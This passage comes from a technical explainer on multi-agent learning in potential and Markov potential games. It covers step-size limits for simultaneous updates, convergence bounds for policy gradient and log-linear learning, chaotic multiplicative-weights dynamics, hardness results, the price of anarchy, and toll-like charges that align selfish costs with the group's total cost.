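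| Round | Agent 1 alone, η = 0.4 | Φ | Both agents, η = 0.4 | Φ | Both agents, η = 0.2 | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 3) | 9 | (0, 3) | 9 | (0, 3) | 9 |
| 1 | (2.4, 3) | 6.12 | (2.4, 0.6) | 14.76 | (1.2, 1.8) | 3.24 |
| 2 | (0.96, 3) | 5.08 | (−0.96, 3.96) | 26.05 | (0.96, 2.04) | 3.01 |
| 3 | (1.824, 3) | 4.71 | (3.744, −0.744) | 48.18 | (1.008, 1.992) | 3.00 |

When agent 1 updates alone, it overshoots its best response of 1.5 each time, but by less and less. When both agents update with the same step size, each tries to close the gap between them as if the other would not move. They therefore pass each other and end up further from the equilibrium at (1, 2), and the distance grows by a factor of 1.4 in every later round. At η = 0.2, the pair settles almost immediately.

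The gap between the two limits can widen as the group grows. Suppose n firms choose quantities, and each extra unit of output lowers the price by 1. Each firm's cost, which is minus its profit, has curvature 2 in its own output, so a firm adjusting alone can use any step below 1. Φ has curvature n + 1 in the direction where all firms expand together, so the limit for simultaneous updates drops to 2/(n + 1), or about 0.18 for ten firms. A full best response in this game is a gradient step of size ½. If all firms best-respond at the same time, two firms converge, three keep overshooting by the same amount, and four or more swing more widely each round until some firm's output hits zero.

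Some actions can't be taken in small steps. Suppose two drivers choose between two identical roads, A and B. Each road takes 10 minutes with one car on it and 20 minutes with two. Both drivers start on road A. Each sees that road B is empty and expects to save 10 minutes by switching, so they both switch, and the next day they both switch back for the same reason. The potential stays at 30 every day, although it would fall to 20 if only one of them switched.

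A little randomness fixes this. If each driver who meets the other tosses a coin to decide whether to switch roads, there is a 50% chance each day that exactly one of them switches. Once that happens, which takes two days on average, each driver has a road to themselves and no reason to switch again. Letting only one driver reconsider each day also works.

### Policy gradient in games with changing states

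Leonardos and colleagues study agents in a Markov potential game that all repeat these steps at the same time:

1. The agents act for a while under their current policies. Each observes the state, its own actions and its own costs, but not the policies or costs of the others.
2. Each agent works out how its long-run cost would change if it slightly raised or lowered each probability in its policy.
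3. It moves its probabilities by a step of size η in the direction that lowers this cost.
4. The new numbers may be negative or fail to add up to 1, so it replaces them with the nearest valid probabilities.

The gradient identity applies to step 3, with policies in place of actions. Correcting the probabilities in step 4 one agent at a time gives the same result as correcting them all together, because the requirement to be valid probabilities applies to each agent separately. The whole round is therefore one step of gradient descent on Φ.

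The proof that these steps lead to an equilibrium has two parts. With n agents, at most A actions each and discount factor γ, the curvature of Φ is at most

2nγA/(1 − γ)³.

Leonardos and colleagues set η to the inverse of this number. Every round that changes the policies then lowers Φ, and longer moves lower it more. Because Φ has a limited range, the agents cannot keep making long moves, so they must eventually make a very short one.

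If every state has some chance of being the starting state, a very short move means that each agent is close to a best response. When the move is very short, no agent can gain much from a small change to its policy. With the others' policies fixed, each agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem, in which a policy that no small change can improve is optimal, though this is not true of optimisation problems in general. The argument covers only one agent changing its policy at a time, so the group may stop at an equilibrium where Φ is above its minimum.

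To reach an equilibrium in which nobody can gain more than ε, the number of rounds needed is at most

16nγD²SAΦₘₐₓ / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²),

where S is the number of states, Φₘₐₓ bounds the size of Φ, and D measures how much more often the agents might visit a state than start in it. The 1/ε² means that halving ε quadruples the number of rounds. The other factors can be enormous. Take two agents with two actions each, two states that are equally likely at the start, γ = 0.9, Φₘₐₓ = 1 and ε = 0.1. The formula then gives about 4.6 billion rounds. This is a worst-case guarantee and not a forecast, but it gives an engineer little help in deciding how long to train. It also promises only that one of the policies along the way is an approximate equilibrium, which need not be the last one.

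The formula assumes that agents know their gradients exactly, but in practice they estimate them from play. An agent multiplies the total reward from a run by a sum with one term for each action it took. Each term has that action's probability in its denominator, so rare actions produce huge, erratic estimates. To limit this, Leonardos and colleagues have each agent pick a random action with a small fixed probability. Their bound for learning from samples is of order 1/ε⁶, so a tenfold improvement in accuracy could take a million times as many rounds, compared with a hundred times as many with exact gradients.

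More recent work has narrowed this gap. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* gives a bound of order 1/ε⁵ for the number of samples when agents learn from ordinary play, and 1/ε⁴ when they have a simulator they can query at will. With exact gradients, the order remains 1/ε². These bounds also cover objectives that are not sums of rewards, such as visiting all parts of an area equally often, as long as the objectives have a potential.

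*Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (2025) studies environments whose rewards and transitions can change in response to the agents' policies while they learn, as when other drivers change their habits once self-driving cars appear. This adds an error term to the guarantee that each gradient step improves the potential, and the term grows with the strength of the environment's response. When agents give a lot of weight to distant rewards, changes in the transitions affect the error more than changes in the rewards do.

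Many agents can't see the full state either. A robot may know its own sensor readings but not exactly where it is, and its best action may depend on everything it has seen so far. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* lets each agent base its policy on only its last m observations and the actions between them. This works if older information matters less over time, so the paper assumes that the gap between any two beliefs about the state shrinks by at least a fixed proportion at every step, whatever the agents do and observe. If the gap halves each time, ten steps reduce it to about a thousandth of its original size.

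This requires a larger table of probabilities, since two actions and two possible observations give 524,288 windows of ten observations. The window has to lengthen only slowly as the required accuracy rises, so the total time grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential. The time doesn't grow exponentially with the number of agents, as it did in earlier methods even though their agents shared information. The result requires that each agent's actions affect only its own local state. In the paper's two simulated tasks, sharing a radio channel and navigating a grid together, the agents converged, and longer windows brought them closer to an equilibrium of the original game.

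### Adding noise to find the lowest potential

The rules so far stop at the first equilibrium they reach. Log-linear learning has agents occasionally choose a worse action, so that the group can leave an equilibrium with a high potential. *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games* (Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2024) describes it as the only learning rule known to lead to the best value of the potential in potential games.

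In each round, one agent, chosen at random, reconsiders its action while the others repeat theirs. It looks at what each of its actions would cost and picks action xᵢ with probability proportional to

exp(−Jᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ)/T).

The number T, often called the temperature, sets the amount of noise. The agent chooses almost at random when T is high and nearly always plays a best response when T is low.

In the long run, the share of time that the group spends at a combination x is proportional to exp(−Φ(x)/T). To see why, take two combinations x and y that differ only in agent i's action. The chance of moving from x to y, divided by the chance of moving back, is

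exp(−(Jᵢ(y) − Jᵢ(x))/T) = exp(−(Φ(y) − Φ(x))/T).

If the group visits combinations x and y in proportion to exp(−Φ/T), it moves from x to y exactly as often as from y to x. This holds for every such pair, so the share of visits to each combination stays constant. Because the group can reach any combination from any other under this rule, no other set of shares stays constant.

Suppose two drones meet head-on. If both pass on the left, each has a cost of 0. If both pass on the right, a longer way round, each has a cost of 1. If they choose sides that lead to a near-collision, each has a cost of 4. Since their costs are always the same, Φ is simply that cost. Passing left and passing right are both equilibria, and their potentials differ by 1. At T = 0.5, the odds in favour of left are

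exp(1/0.5) = e² ≈ 7.4 to 1.

Over many rounds, the drones pass on the left 88% of the time and on the right 12%, and they almost never choose different sides.

Lowering T improves the odds but makes it harder to leave the wrong equilibrium. To get from right to left, one drone must first switch alone, which raises its cost from 1 to 4. At T = 0.5, the drone whose turn it is switches with probability about 1 in 404, and the next move undoes the switch about half the time, so the drones need about 810 rounds on average. Halving T to 0.25 raises the odds to 55 to 1 but increases the average wait to about 326,000 rounds.

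A large group is also harder to keep near the minimum because many combinations are only slightly worse than the best one. In the whole-number version of the position example, the best combination has Φ = 3 and the next best have Φ = 5. At T = 0.5, the best is 55 times as likely as any one of the next best, but there are six of those, so the best has a probability of only 90%. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents, so larger groups need a lower T to stay near the minimum, which increases the waiting times.

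Maddux and colleagues prove the first general bound on how long log-linear learning takes to bring the expected potential within ε of its best value. The bound grows polynomially in 1/ε, provided that ε is smaller than the gap between the best and second-best values of the potential. It grows exponentially in the number of agents. Suppose ten agents have four actions each, and the potential runs from 0 to 1, with one best combination of actions and the next 0.1 lower. The bound for getting within 0.05 of the best value then exceeds 10³⁰⁰ rounds. Actual learning may be far quicker, but Maddux and colleagues argue that no method can avoid exponential growth in every game, since finding the best value of an arbitrary potential is NP-complete. If the agents are interchangeable, the growth is only polynomial in their number.

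The rule also requires each agent to know the payoff that each of its actions would have given. Maddux and colleagues analyse a version in which the agent compares its current action with one alternative, and find a similar convergence time. They also show that the guarantee still holds when the measured payoffs contain small errors.

### Cycles and chaos on two roads

Many learning programs use multiplicative weights. An agent keeps a probability for each action, shrinks the probabilities of higher-cost actions more than those of lower-cost ones, and rescales them to add up to 1. The rule has two common versions. For an action with expected cost c and a learning rate δ between 0 and 1, the exponential version multiplies the probability by (1 − δ)ᶜ and the linear version by 1 − δc. When δ is small, the two are nearly the same.

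Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017), in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, found that the two versions behave very differently when δ is large and constant. In their example, two agents each choose between two identical roads, and the cost of a road is half the number of agents on it. Both agents start with the same probability of choosing road 1, which can be any value except ½, and δ is 1 − e⁻¹⁰, just below 1. Under the exponential version, almost every such start leads to a cycle in which both agents choose road 1 with a probability of about 0.86 one day and 0.14 the next. They choose the same road on about three days in four, compared with half the days if each agent always chose between the roads with equal probability.

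With the linear version and the same δ, both agents' probabilities are almost exactly ½ after one update. Palaiopanos and colleagues prove that the linear version lowers the expected potential at every round in every congestion game, except at resting points, where the probabilities no longer change. The agents may have different learning rates, as long as every factor 1 − δc stays positive. If the agents start with a positive probability of choosing every action and the resting points are isolated, they converge to a Nash equilibrium. An engineer who can choose the rule could therefore avoid the cycles without tuning the learning rate, at least when agents know the expected cost of every action.

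Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, extend the failure of the exponential version to a large population. Commuters choose between two routes, and the cost of each route is proportional to its traffic. Let x be the share on route 1 and b its share at equilibrium. Each day the share becomes

x / (x + (1 − x) exp(a(x − b))),

where a is proportional to the number of commuters and rises with the learning rate. Close to the equilibrium, one day of learning multiplies the deviation by 1 − ab(1 − b). The equilibrium is unstable when this factor falls below −1, which happens when

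a > 2/(b(1 − b)).

The threshold is 8 for an even split. Palaiopanos and colleagues' two agents follow the same formula with a = 10, which is just above the threshold.

When the equilibrium is an even split, a population beyond the threshold ends up alternating between two states. When it is uneven, raising the parameter a far enough always leads to chaos. Cycles of every length then exist, and some nearly identical starting points lead to histories that repeatedly drift apart. Palaiopanos and colleagues found the same with two agents and unequal roads. The population has an exact potential throughout, with a single minimum at the equilibrium, but the commuters don't reach it because they all react to yesterday's traffic at once.

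In these cycles, the average share on each route still converges exactly to b, so someone who looked only at monthly averages would wrongly conclude that the commuters had reached equilibrium. Congestion costs rise with the square of the traffic, so the swings raise the average total cost. With an even split and a = 10, it is about 1.5 times its value at equilibrium, and it approaches twice that value as a grows. The equilibrium has the lowest possible total cost in this model, so all of the excess comes from learning.

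Adding commuters has the same effect as raising the learning rate, so a rate that works well in a small trial can fail when more people adopt the same software. The usual remedy is to reduce the learning rate over time. Chotibut and colleagues point out that a large population can still go through a very long chaotic period before it settles, and that if the population keeps growing, the chaos may never end.

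Randomised equilibria raise another difficulty for gradient rules. Return to the two drivers with travel times of 10 and 20 minutes, and let p and q be their probabilities of using road A. The expected potential is

25 + 20(p − ½)(q − ½).

At p = q = ½ both slopes are zero, so neither driver has a reason to change. But if one driver becomes slightly more likely to take A and the other slightly more likely to take B, the potential falls, and gradient steps widen the difference until each driver has a separate road. Random errors in their estimates are enough to create this initial difference.

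Michou and colleagues want agents to reach the symmetric equilibrium, where all agents use the same probabilities, at a known speed and to stay there. They add a penalty for differing from the group's average probabilities. In the two-driver example, a penalty weight above 10 makes the symmetric point the only minimum. Each agent needs to observe only the travel times and the number of cars on the roads it used. After t rounds, the most any agent can expect to gain by deviating is of order 1/t^⅓, so cutting it tenfold takes about a thousand times as many rounds.

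This guarantee applies to the probabilities in use at each round, whereas an earlier one, of order 1/t^⅕, applied to the average over the whole learning period. The new guarantee covers games where all agents have the same options and each extra user raises a resource's cost. However, the agents are no longer purely selfish, because each must account for the penalty as well as its own cost. The two drivers would also expect 15-minute trips at the symmetric equilibrium, compared with 10 minutes if they took separate roads.

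When agents learn at different rates, some can benefit during learning while others lose out. In *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*, Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026) simulated commuters from two starting areas who learn routes by trial and error, on a small invented network and a simplified map of the Amsterdam metro. They tracked total travel cost during learning as a multiple of the lowest possible cost. After a network gained a new connection, the faster learners took more of the benefit before the others adapted. Overall efficiency could improve while inequality grew. The potential would not show this because it doesn't measure who gains.

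### How long finding an equilibrium can take

Even a rule that always converges may be too slow to use. In fictitious play, one of the oldest learning rules, each agent assumes that the others will choose each action as often as they have in the past, and plays a best response to those frequencies. Monderer and Shapley proved that in potential games the frequencies approach a Nash equilibrium, but their proof gives no useful limit on how long this takes.

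Panageas, Patris and colleagues (2023) showed in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games* that fictitious play can take exponentially long to reach an equilibrium, even when two agents always receive the same payoff. In their example, one agent picks a row of a table and the other picks a column. Most entries are zero, and the rest form a spiral of payoffs 1, 2, 3 and so on from a corner to the centre, where the only equilibrium lies. From each payoff before the centre, one of the agents can reach the next by changing its own action.

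Agents that took turns playing best responses to the current action would follow the spiral to the centre in 2n − 2 moves, where n is the number of rows. In fictitious play, they must repeat each new action until it outweighs all their earlier choices, and the next action takes far longer still. The number of rounds grows at least as fast as

4ⁿ((n/2 − 2)!)⁴.

This expression is about 1.4 billion for ten actions and about 3 × 10³⁰ for twenty. The result does not depend on how agents break ties, and a random starting point helps only slightly.

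A different rule solves that game quickly, but there may be no rule that is quick in every potential game. The complexity class PLS contains problems of finding a point that no single small change can improve, where each improvement is easy to find but the sequence of improvements may be very long. In 2004, Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar proved that finding an equilibrium without randomisation in a network congestion game is PLS-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in the class. However, Michou and colleagues note that a computer can find such an equilibrium in polynomial time if all drivers share the same start and destination.

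Finding an equilibrium of a congestion game is as hard as any problem in the class CLS, even if the equilibrium may be randomised. CLS covers searches for the low points of smooth functions. *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (2020) proved that it consists of exactly the problems that belong to both PLS and PPAD, the class that captures the difficulty of finding equilibria in general games. Babichenko and Rubinstein (2020) used this result to prove the hardness of congestion games in *Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games*. Their proof relied on interactions among five agents, and it left open whether actual road networks, or games made up only of two-agent interactions, might be easier.

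Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan (2026) settled both questions in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games*. The problem is CLS-complete for drivers on a network, even when the delay on each road is proportional to its traffic. It is also CLS-complete for networks of agents with two actions each, where both agents in a linked pair receive the same payoff from their link. These networks are the simplest form of the pairwise structure in the path planners.

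Earlier hardness proofs did not carry over to pairwise games because they used functions with squared terms. The potential of a pairwise game has no such terms, since an agent's expected cost is linear in its own probabilities. Anagnostides and colleagues replaced each square with a product of two copies of the variable. They built the game so that at any equilibrium, either the two copies match or a solution can be recovered from the agents' choices in another way.

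These results give strong evidence that no method, whether selfish or central, can quickly find an exact equilibrium in every such game. They are consistent with the 1/ε² bound for policy gradient, because the ε needed for an exact solution can shrink exponentially with the size of the game, which makes 1/ε² grow exponentially. If agents can tolerate a moderate ε, the hardness results do not apply directly, and the step size and the quality of the cost estimates are likely to matter more.

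The table compares the main rules for games with an exact potential.

| Update rule | What each agent needs | Guarantee | Speed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-at-a-time improvement | Cost of its alternatives, while others wait | Ends at an equilibrium in finite games | Can take exponentially many moves | Stops at an equilibrium with a high potential |
| Simultaneous gradient steps | Slope of its own cost | Potential falls if steps are below 2/L | Depends on the curvature of the potential | Steps that are safe for one agent make the group diverge |
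| Independent policy gradient | State, own actions and own costs | Some policy along the way is an approximate equilibrium | Order 1/ε² with exact gradients; 1/ε⁵ from samples of play | Very large constants when agents look far ahead |
| Log-linear learning | Cost of each of its actions, while others wait | Favours the lowest potential in the long run | Exponential in the number of agents in the worst case | Long waits at the wrong equilibrium when noise is low |
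| Exponential multiplicative weights, constant rate | Expected cost of each of its actions | None at high learning rates | – | Cycles or chaos as the rate or population grows |
| Linear multiplicative weights, constant rate | Expected cost of each of its actions | Expected potential falls every round in congestion games | No general bound | Can settle where agents still collide by chance |
| Gradient steps with a penalty for differing | Costs and number of users on the resources it used | Reaches the symmetric equilibrium in symmetric congestion games | Possible gain shrinks as 1/t^⅓ | Needs every agent to follow the penalty |
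| Fictitious play | Others' past actions and its own cost function | Long-run frequencies approach an equilibrium | Can be worse than exponential in the number of actions | Old experience outweighs new |

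## Checking whether a lower potential is better for the group

In a prisoner's dilemma from Monderer and Shapley's 1996 paper, the potential is best when both players defect, which is the worst outcome for the pair. Each player receives 6 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 9 and the cooperator receives 0. These are payoffs, so higher numbers are better here, including for the potential.

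| Choices | Payoffs | Potential | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 and 6 | 0 | 12 |
| One defects | 9 and 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Both defect | 1 and 1 | 4 | 2 |

A player gains 3 by defecting against a cooperator and 1 by defecting against a defector, so the potential rises from 0 to 3 and then to 4 as first one player and then the other defects. The pair's total payoff falls from 12 to 9 and then to 2. A learning rule that is better at optimising the potential doesn't help. Noisy updating, for example, favours the highest potential in the long run, which here is mutual defection. An engineer who has found a potential and an update rule that improves it still has to check whether improving the potential also improves the group's total payoff.

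### What the potential leaves out

Φ tracks only the mover's own cost, but the total cost C also includes what agent i's move does to everyone else:

change in C = change in Φ + Σⱼ (change in Jⱼ), where j runs over the other agents.

Economists call the last sum an externality. In the dilemma, the first player to defect gains 3 and the other player loses 6. When the other player also defects, that player gains 1 and the first defector loses 8.

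In the example of two agents choosing positions, the total cost is

C(x) = x₁² + (x₂ − 3)² + 2(x₁ − x₂)².

The distance between the agents adds to both agents' costs, so the total cost C counts that term twice, but Φ counts it only once. Minimising Φ therefore gives too little weight to closeness. Setting the slopes of C to zero gives 3x₁ = 2x₂ and 3x₂ = 2x₁ + 3, so C has its minimum of 3.6 at (1.2, 1.8). Selfish play stops at (1, 2), where C is 4.

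Both agents would be better off at (1.2, 1.8), with costs of 1.8 each instead of 2, but they wouldn't stay there, because agent 1's best response is to move back to 0.9. That move lowers its own cost by 0.18 and raises agent 2's by 0.45, so the potential Φ falls from 3.24 to 3.06 while the total cost rises from 3.6 to 3.87.

The equilibrium is only about 11% worse than the optimum. If the agents put a weight of ½ on the distance instead of 1, the gap rises to 12.5%. Bindel and colleagues proved that 12.5% is the largest possible gap in their opinion model when influence between neighbours is mutual, for networks of any size.

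The excess can be much larger when one agent bears a cost that another agent controls. Adding 10x₂² to agent 1's cost leaves Φ and the equilibrium unchanged, because agent 1 doesn't control x₂. The total cost at the equilibrium is then 44, but the agents could reduce it to about 8.2 by both moving close to 0.

### When the lowest potential costs at most twice the optimum

For two common kinds of cost, Φ always lies between half the total cost and the total cost. One is the pairwise form used by the path planners. Let P be the sum of the private costs, and let Q be the sum of the pair costs with each pair counted once. Then Φ = P + Q and C = P + 2Q. If none of these costs is negative,

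C/2 ≤ Φ ≤ C.

The same holds for congestion games in which the cost of a resource rises linearly with its number of users. Suppose the cost to each of n users is an + b, where a and b are not negative. The resource then contributes an² + bn to C and, by Rosenthal's formula, an(n + 1)/2 + bn to Φ. Its contribution to Φ is at least half its contribution to C and never exceeds it.

Now let m be the combination of actions with the lowest potential and o the one with the lowest total cost. Then

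C(m) ≤ 2Φ(m) ≤ 2Φ(o) ≤ 2C(o).

The outer steps use the bounds on Φ, and the middle step holds because m minimises Φ. A group that reaches the lowest potential therefore has at most twice the lowest possible total cost.

In the pairwise form, the ratio can come very close to two. Suppose two delivery robots use the same corridor and delay each other by 10 minutes each. Either could avoid the other by taking a detour that adds 11 minutes to its own trip. Neither does, because the detour would add more time than the delay, so the total delay is 20 minutes. If one of them took the detour, the total would be 11 minutes, which makes the ratio about 1.82. With a detour of 10.1 minutes, the ratio would be 1.98. But the outcome with the lowest potential is often much better than the bound. For the four commuters who choose between a bridge and a ring road, two cars on each road minimise both the potential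 and the total travel time, which is 38 minutes.

The bound weakens when travel time rises more steeply with the number of users. If it rises with the square of that number, Φ can be as low as about a third of C, and the factor of two becomes three. If it rises with the d-th power, the factor becomes d + 1.

The requirement that costs are not negative also matters. Gilles, Mallozzi and Messalli (2021), in *Emergent Collaboration in Social Purpose Games*, describe n users of a common resource of size 1, such as a fishery. User i extracts xᵢ and receives

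xᵢ(1 − X),

where X is the total extraction, so what each unit is worth depends on how much of the resource is left. Written as costs, this game has the pairwise form, with pair costs xᵢxⱼ and private costs xᵢ² − xᵢ. The private costs are negative whenever a user extracts something but not everything, so the bound doesn't apply.

At the equilibrium, each user takes 1/(n + 1), and the total payoff is n/(n + 1)². The highest possible total is ¼, which the users would get by taking half the resource between them. Three users at equilibrium get 75% of that total, but 99 users get only 4%. The loss occurs because each user ignores how its extraction reduces the value of everyone else's. The users have not settled on a poor equilibrium when a better one exists, since this equilibrium is the only one and has the best possible potential.

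### How bad an equilibrium can be

The factor of two applies where Φ is lowest, but selfish agents may stop at an equilibrium x that doesn't minimise Φ. The argument relies on Φ(x) ≤ Φ(o), which can fail at such an equilibrium. For the two drones that meet head-on, passing on the right is an equilibrium with a total cost of 2, although passing on the left has a total cost of 0.

The price of anarchy measures this worst case as the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. The best-known example comes from the economist Arthur Pigou, who in 1920 described two roads between the same places. In a modern version, one road is wide and always takes 60 minutes. The other is narrow and takes 60 × s minutes, where s is the share of drivers using it. There are so many drivers that no single driver noticeably affects the traffic.

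The narrow road is never slower than the wide one, so at equilibrium everyone takes it and spends 60 minutes. If half of the drivers used each road, those on the narrow road would need 30 minutes and the others 60, an average of 45. Nobody would have a longer trip than at equilibrium. The price of anarchy is 60/45 = 4/3.

Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos later proved that no road network does worse than this when each driver's effect is negligible and travel times rise linearly with traffic. The ratio can be larger when travel times are not linear. If the narrow road takes 60s¹⁰ minutes, everyone still uses it at equilibrium, but the best split diverts just enough drivers to keep it fast. The ratio is then about 3.5, and it grows without limit as the power rises.

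When each agent is large enough to affect the traffic, linear congestion games have a higher price of anarchy. George Christodoulou and Elias Koutsoupias proved in 2005 that it is 5/2. The following argument for the upper bound doesn't use the potential at all. Let x be any equilibrium and o the combination with the lowest total cost. No agent can gain by switching alone to its action in o, so

C(x) ≤ Σᵢ Jᵢ(oᵢ, x₋ᵢ).

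Take a resource with n users at x and k users at o, and suppose that each user's cost equals the number of users. An agent that switched to it would find at most n + 1 users there, itself included, so the resource adds at most k(n + 1) to the right-hand side. For whole numbers that aren't negative,

k(n + 1) ≤ (5/3)k² + (1/3)n².

The resource contributes k² to C(o) and n² to C(x). Adding up over all resources therefore gives

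C(x) ≤ (5/3)C(o) + (1/3)C(x),

which rearranges to C(x) ≤ (5/2)C(o). The argument also works for other linear costs. Bounds obtained in this way are called smoothness bounds.

Three agents and six resources are enough to reach 5/2. Again, each resource costs each user as much as it has users.

| Agent | Short option | Long option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | g₁, h₁ | g₂, h₂, h₃ |
| 2 | g₂, h₂ | g₃, h₃, h₁ |
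| 3 | g₃, h₃ | g₁, h₁, h₂ |

If all three agents take their short options, they share nothing and each has a cost of 2, for a total of 6. If all three take their long options, each h has two users and each g has one, so each agent's cost is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, for a total of 15. This is also an equilibrium, because an agent that switched alone to its short option would be the third user of its h and the second user of its g, and its cost would still be 5. The potential is 12 at this equilibrium and 6 when all three take their short options, so the factor of two doesn't apply to the long options.

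Christodoulou and Koutsoupias also showed that the best equilibrium of a linear congestion game has a total cost at most 1.6 times the optimum. The bound for the worst equilibrium is 2.5, so the total cost can depend considerably on which equilibrium the agents find.

### Price of anarchy when states change

Research on Markov potential games usually works with rewards rather than costs, so it defines the price of anarchy as the total reward at an equilibrium divided by the highest possible total. Higher values are better, up to a maximum of 1.

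Chen, Zhang and Doan (2022), in *Convergence and Price of Anarchy Guarantees of the Softmax Policy Gradient*, extend the smoothness argument to these games. Let Vᵢ(π) be agent i's long-run reward under policies π, and V(π) the sum over all agents. The argument needs two numbers λ and μ such that, for every π and π*,

Σᵢ Vᵢ(πᵢ*, π₋ᵢ) ≥ λV(π*) − μV(π).

The left side adds up what each agent would receive if it alone switched to its part of π*. If π is an equilibrium, no agent can increase its reward by switching, so the left side is at most V(π). Therefore, V(π) is at least λ/(1 + μ) times V(π*). If λ and μ are both 1, the total reward at every equilibrium is at least half of the best total reward.

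They also prove a bound for agents that are still learning, provided that the agents take turns. In each round, every agent works out its best response, but only the one that would gain most changes its policy. If the total reward is well below the bound, the agents' possible gains must add up to a large amount, so the largest gain raises the potential by at least a fixed percentage. This can't happen often, because the potential has a maximum. For example, suppose there are five agents with exact best responses, λ and μ are 1, and the potential can grow at most a hundredfold. The total reward is then below 45% of the best possible in at most 117 rounds. The result requires a positive potential that never exceeds the total reward, and someone must compare the agents' gains to decide whose turn it is.

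The smoothness condition is hard to check because it involves long-run rewards under every combination of policies. *Markov Games with Decoupled Dynamics* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that checking the rewards at each step is enough if the agents have separate dynamics, as in many robot planners, and each agent's policy depends only on its own local state.

Knowing the price of anarchy at each step isn't enough, however. In a counterexample by Zhang and colleagues, two agents with the same rewards each pick A or B, which puts them at X or Y for the next two steps. In the first, they receive 2 if they are in the same place and 0 otherwise. In the second, they receive 0 if both are at X, 1 if they are apart and 2 if both are at Y. On its own, the first step has a price of anarchy of ½, because two agents who each toss a coin expect 1 instead of 2. The second step's only equilibrium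 is also its best outcome.

Over the whole game, each agent receives 2 if both pick A, 4 if both pick B and 1 if they differ. If each picks A with probability ¾, either action gives an agent 1.75 on average, so this is an equilibrium. It achieves 1.75/4 = 7/16 of the best total, less than one would expect from the price of anarchy of either step alone.

These bounds do not show whether taking turns leads to better outcomes than updating simultaneously. The 2022 paper by Chen and colleagues includes an experiment with two, three and five agents that all receive the same reward. Each agent's action sets its local state to 0 or 1 and works as intended 90% of the time. The reward is higher when more agents are in the same state. The experiment compares plain policy gradient with natural policy gradient, which multiplies the probability of each action by an exponential of its advantage over the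 agent's average. Over ten random starts, natural policy gradient with simultaneous updates was fastest and reached the highest total reward. Natural policy gradient with turns came second, and plain policy gradient with simultaneous updates came last.

Later work is more favourable to taking turns. Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Best-Response Dynamics for Cooperation in Markov Potential Games*, report that taking turns significantly improved cooperation for several variants of policy gradient, in both classic and more complex games. They also prove that convergence results for a single learner carry over to Markov potential games when only one agent updates at a time, and they bound how far the resulting policies can be from optimal cooperation. An agent that learns while the others wait faces a fixed environment. The simultaneous learners in the 2022 experiment may have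 benefited from exact gradients, because they did not have to estimate their rewards while the other agents were changing.

### Making the total cost the potential

A designer who can change the agents' costs can remove the mismatch between Φ and C. Suppose each agent pays, in addition to its own cost, a charge equal to the effect of its action on everyone else:

τᵢ(x) = Σⱼ [Jⱼ(x) − Jⱼ(bᵢ, x₋ᵢ)], where j runs over the other agents.

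Here bᵢ is a fixed baseline action for agent i, such as staying at home. Agent i now minimises

Jᵢ(x) + τᵢ(x) = C(x) − Σⱼ Jⱼ(bᵢ, x₋ᵢ).

The last sum does not contain xᵢ, so this quantity and C change by the same amount when agent i moves. The total cost before charges is therefore an exact potential. This works for any costs, including those that had no potential without the charges.

In the prisoner's dilemma, with cooperation as the baseline, a player who defects against a cooperator reduces the other's payoff from 6 to 0 and has the difference, 6, deducted from their own payoff. Defecting against a defector reduces the other's payoff from 9 to 1, so the deduction is 8.

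| Choices | Payoffs before charges | Charges | Payoffs after charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 and 6 | 0 and 0 | 6 and 6 |
| One defects | 9 and 0 | 6 and 0 | 3 and 0 |
| Both defect | 1 and 1 | 8 and 8 | −7 and −7 |

Defecting now lowers a player's payoff by 3 if the other cooperates and by 7 if the other defects, the same amounts by which it lowered the original total payoff. Both players therefore cooperate, and neither pays anything.

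On a road, the charge is a toll. If the road takes c(n) minutes with n drivers, the last driver to join delays each of the n − 1 others by c(n) − c(n − 1) minutes. The toll should therefore be worth

(n − 1)(c(n) − c(n − 1))

minutes. Travel time and toll then add up to nc(n) − (n − 1)c(n − 1). Adding these amounts over the drivers one at a time, as in Rosenthal's formula, cancels everything except nc(n), the total time that drivers spend on the road.

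For Pigou's narrow road, the toll is 60s minutes when a share s of drivers uses it. Drivers are indifferent between the roads when 60s + 60s = 60, so half take each road and the average trip falls to 45 minutes.

In the position example, suppose each agent's cost also includes the other agent's distance term, which doubles that term. Agent 1 then minimises x₁² + 2(x₁ − x₂)², so its best response changes from x₂/2 to 2x₂/3. Agent 2's best response becomes 1 + 2x₁/3. The agents now settle at (1.2, 1.8), the point with the lowest total cost.

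A related repair adds a multiple w of the group's total to every agent's own cost or payoff. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, ask how large w must be before a best outcome for the group becomes an equilibrium. They call the smallest such value the game's selfishness level. In Monderer and Shapley's dilemma, it is 1, because the first defection brings the defector 3 and reduces the total by 3. In a prisoner's dilemma with n players, where a cooperator gives up c so that each of the others gains b, the level is

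c/(b(n − 1) − c).

If c is 1 and b is 2, the level is 1 for two players but 1/17 for ten, because each defection harms more players in the larger group.

Apt and Schäfer prove that the level is finite for every finite game with an ordinal potential, but infinite for firms that choose quantities. The position example shows why this can happen with smooth costs. At (1.2, 1.8), the slope of the total cost is zero, so no multiple of it can offset an agent's incentive to move back towards its target. Sharing the total can still help when the level is infinite. With w = 1, the agents settle at (1.125, 1.875), which reduces the total cost from 4 to about 3.66, close to the minimum of 3.6.

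### Information, money and remaining bad equilibria

The charges depend on what the others' costs would have been if agent i had taken its baseline action. For a road, a planner can calculate this from the number of cars and how travel time rises with traffic. The calculation is harder for a driving policy that has been interacting with eight other cars for a minute, because the designer would need a simulator that could replay the minute without that car and predict how the other cars would have reacted.

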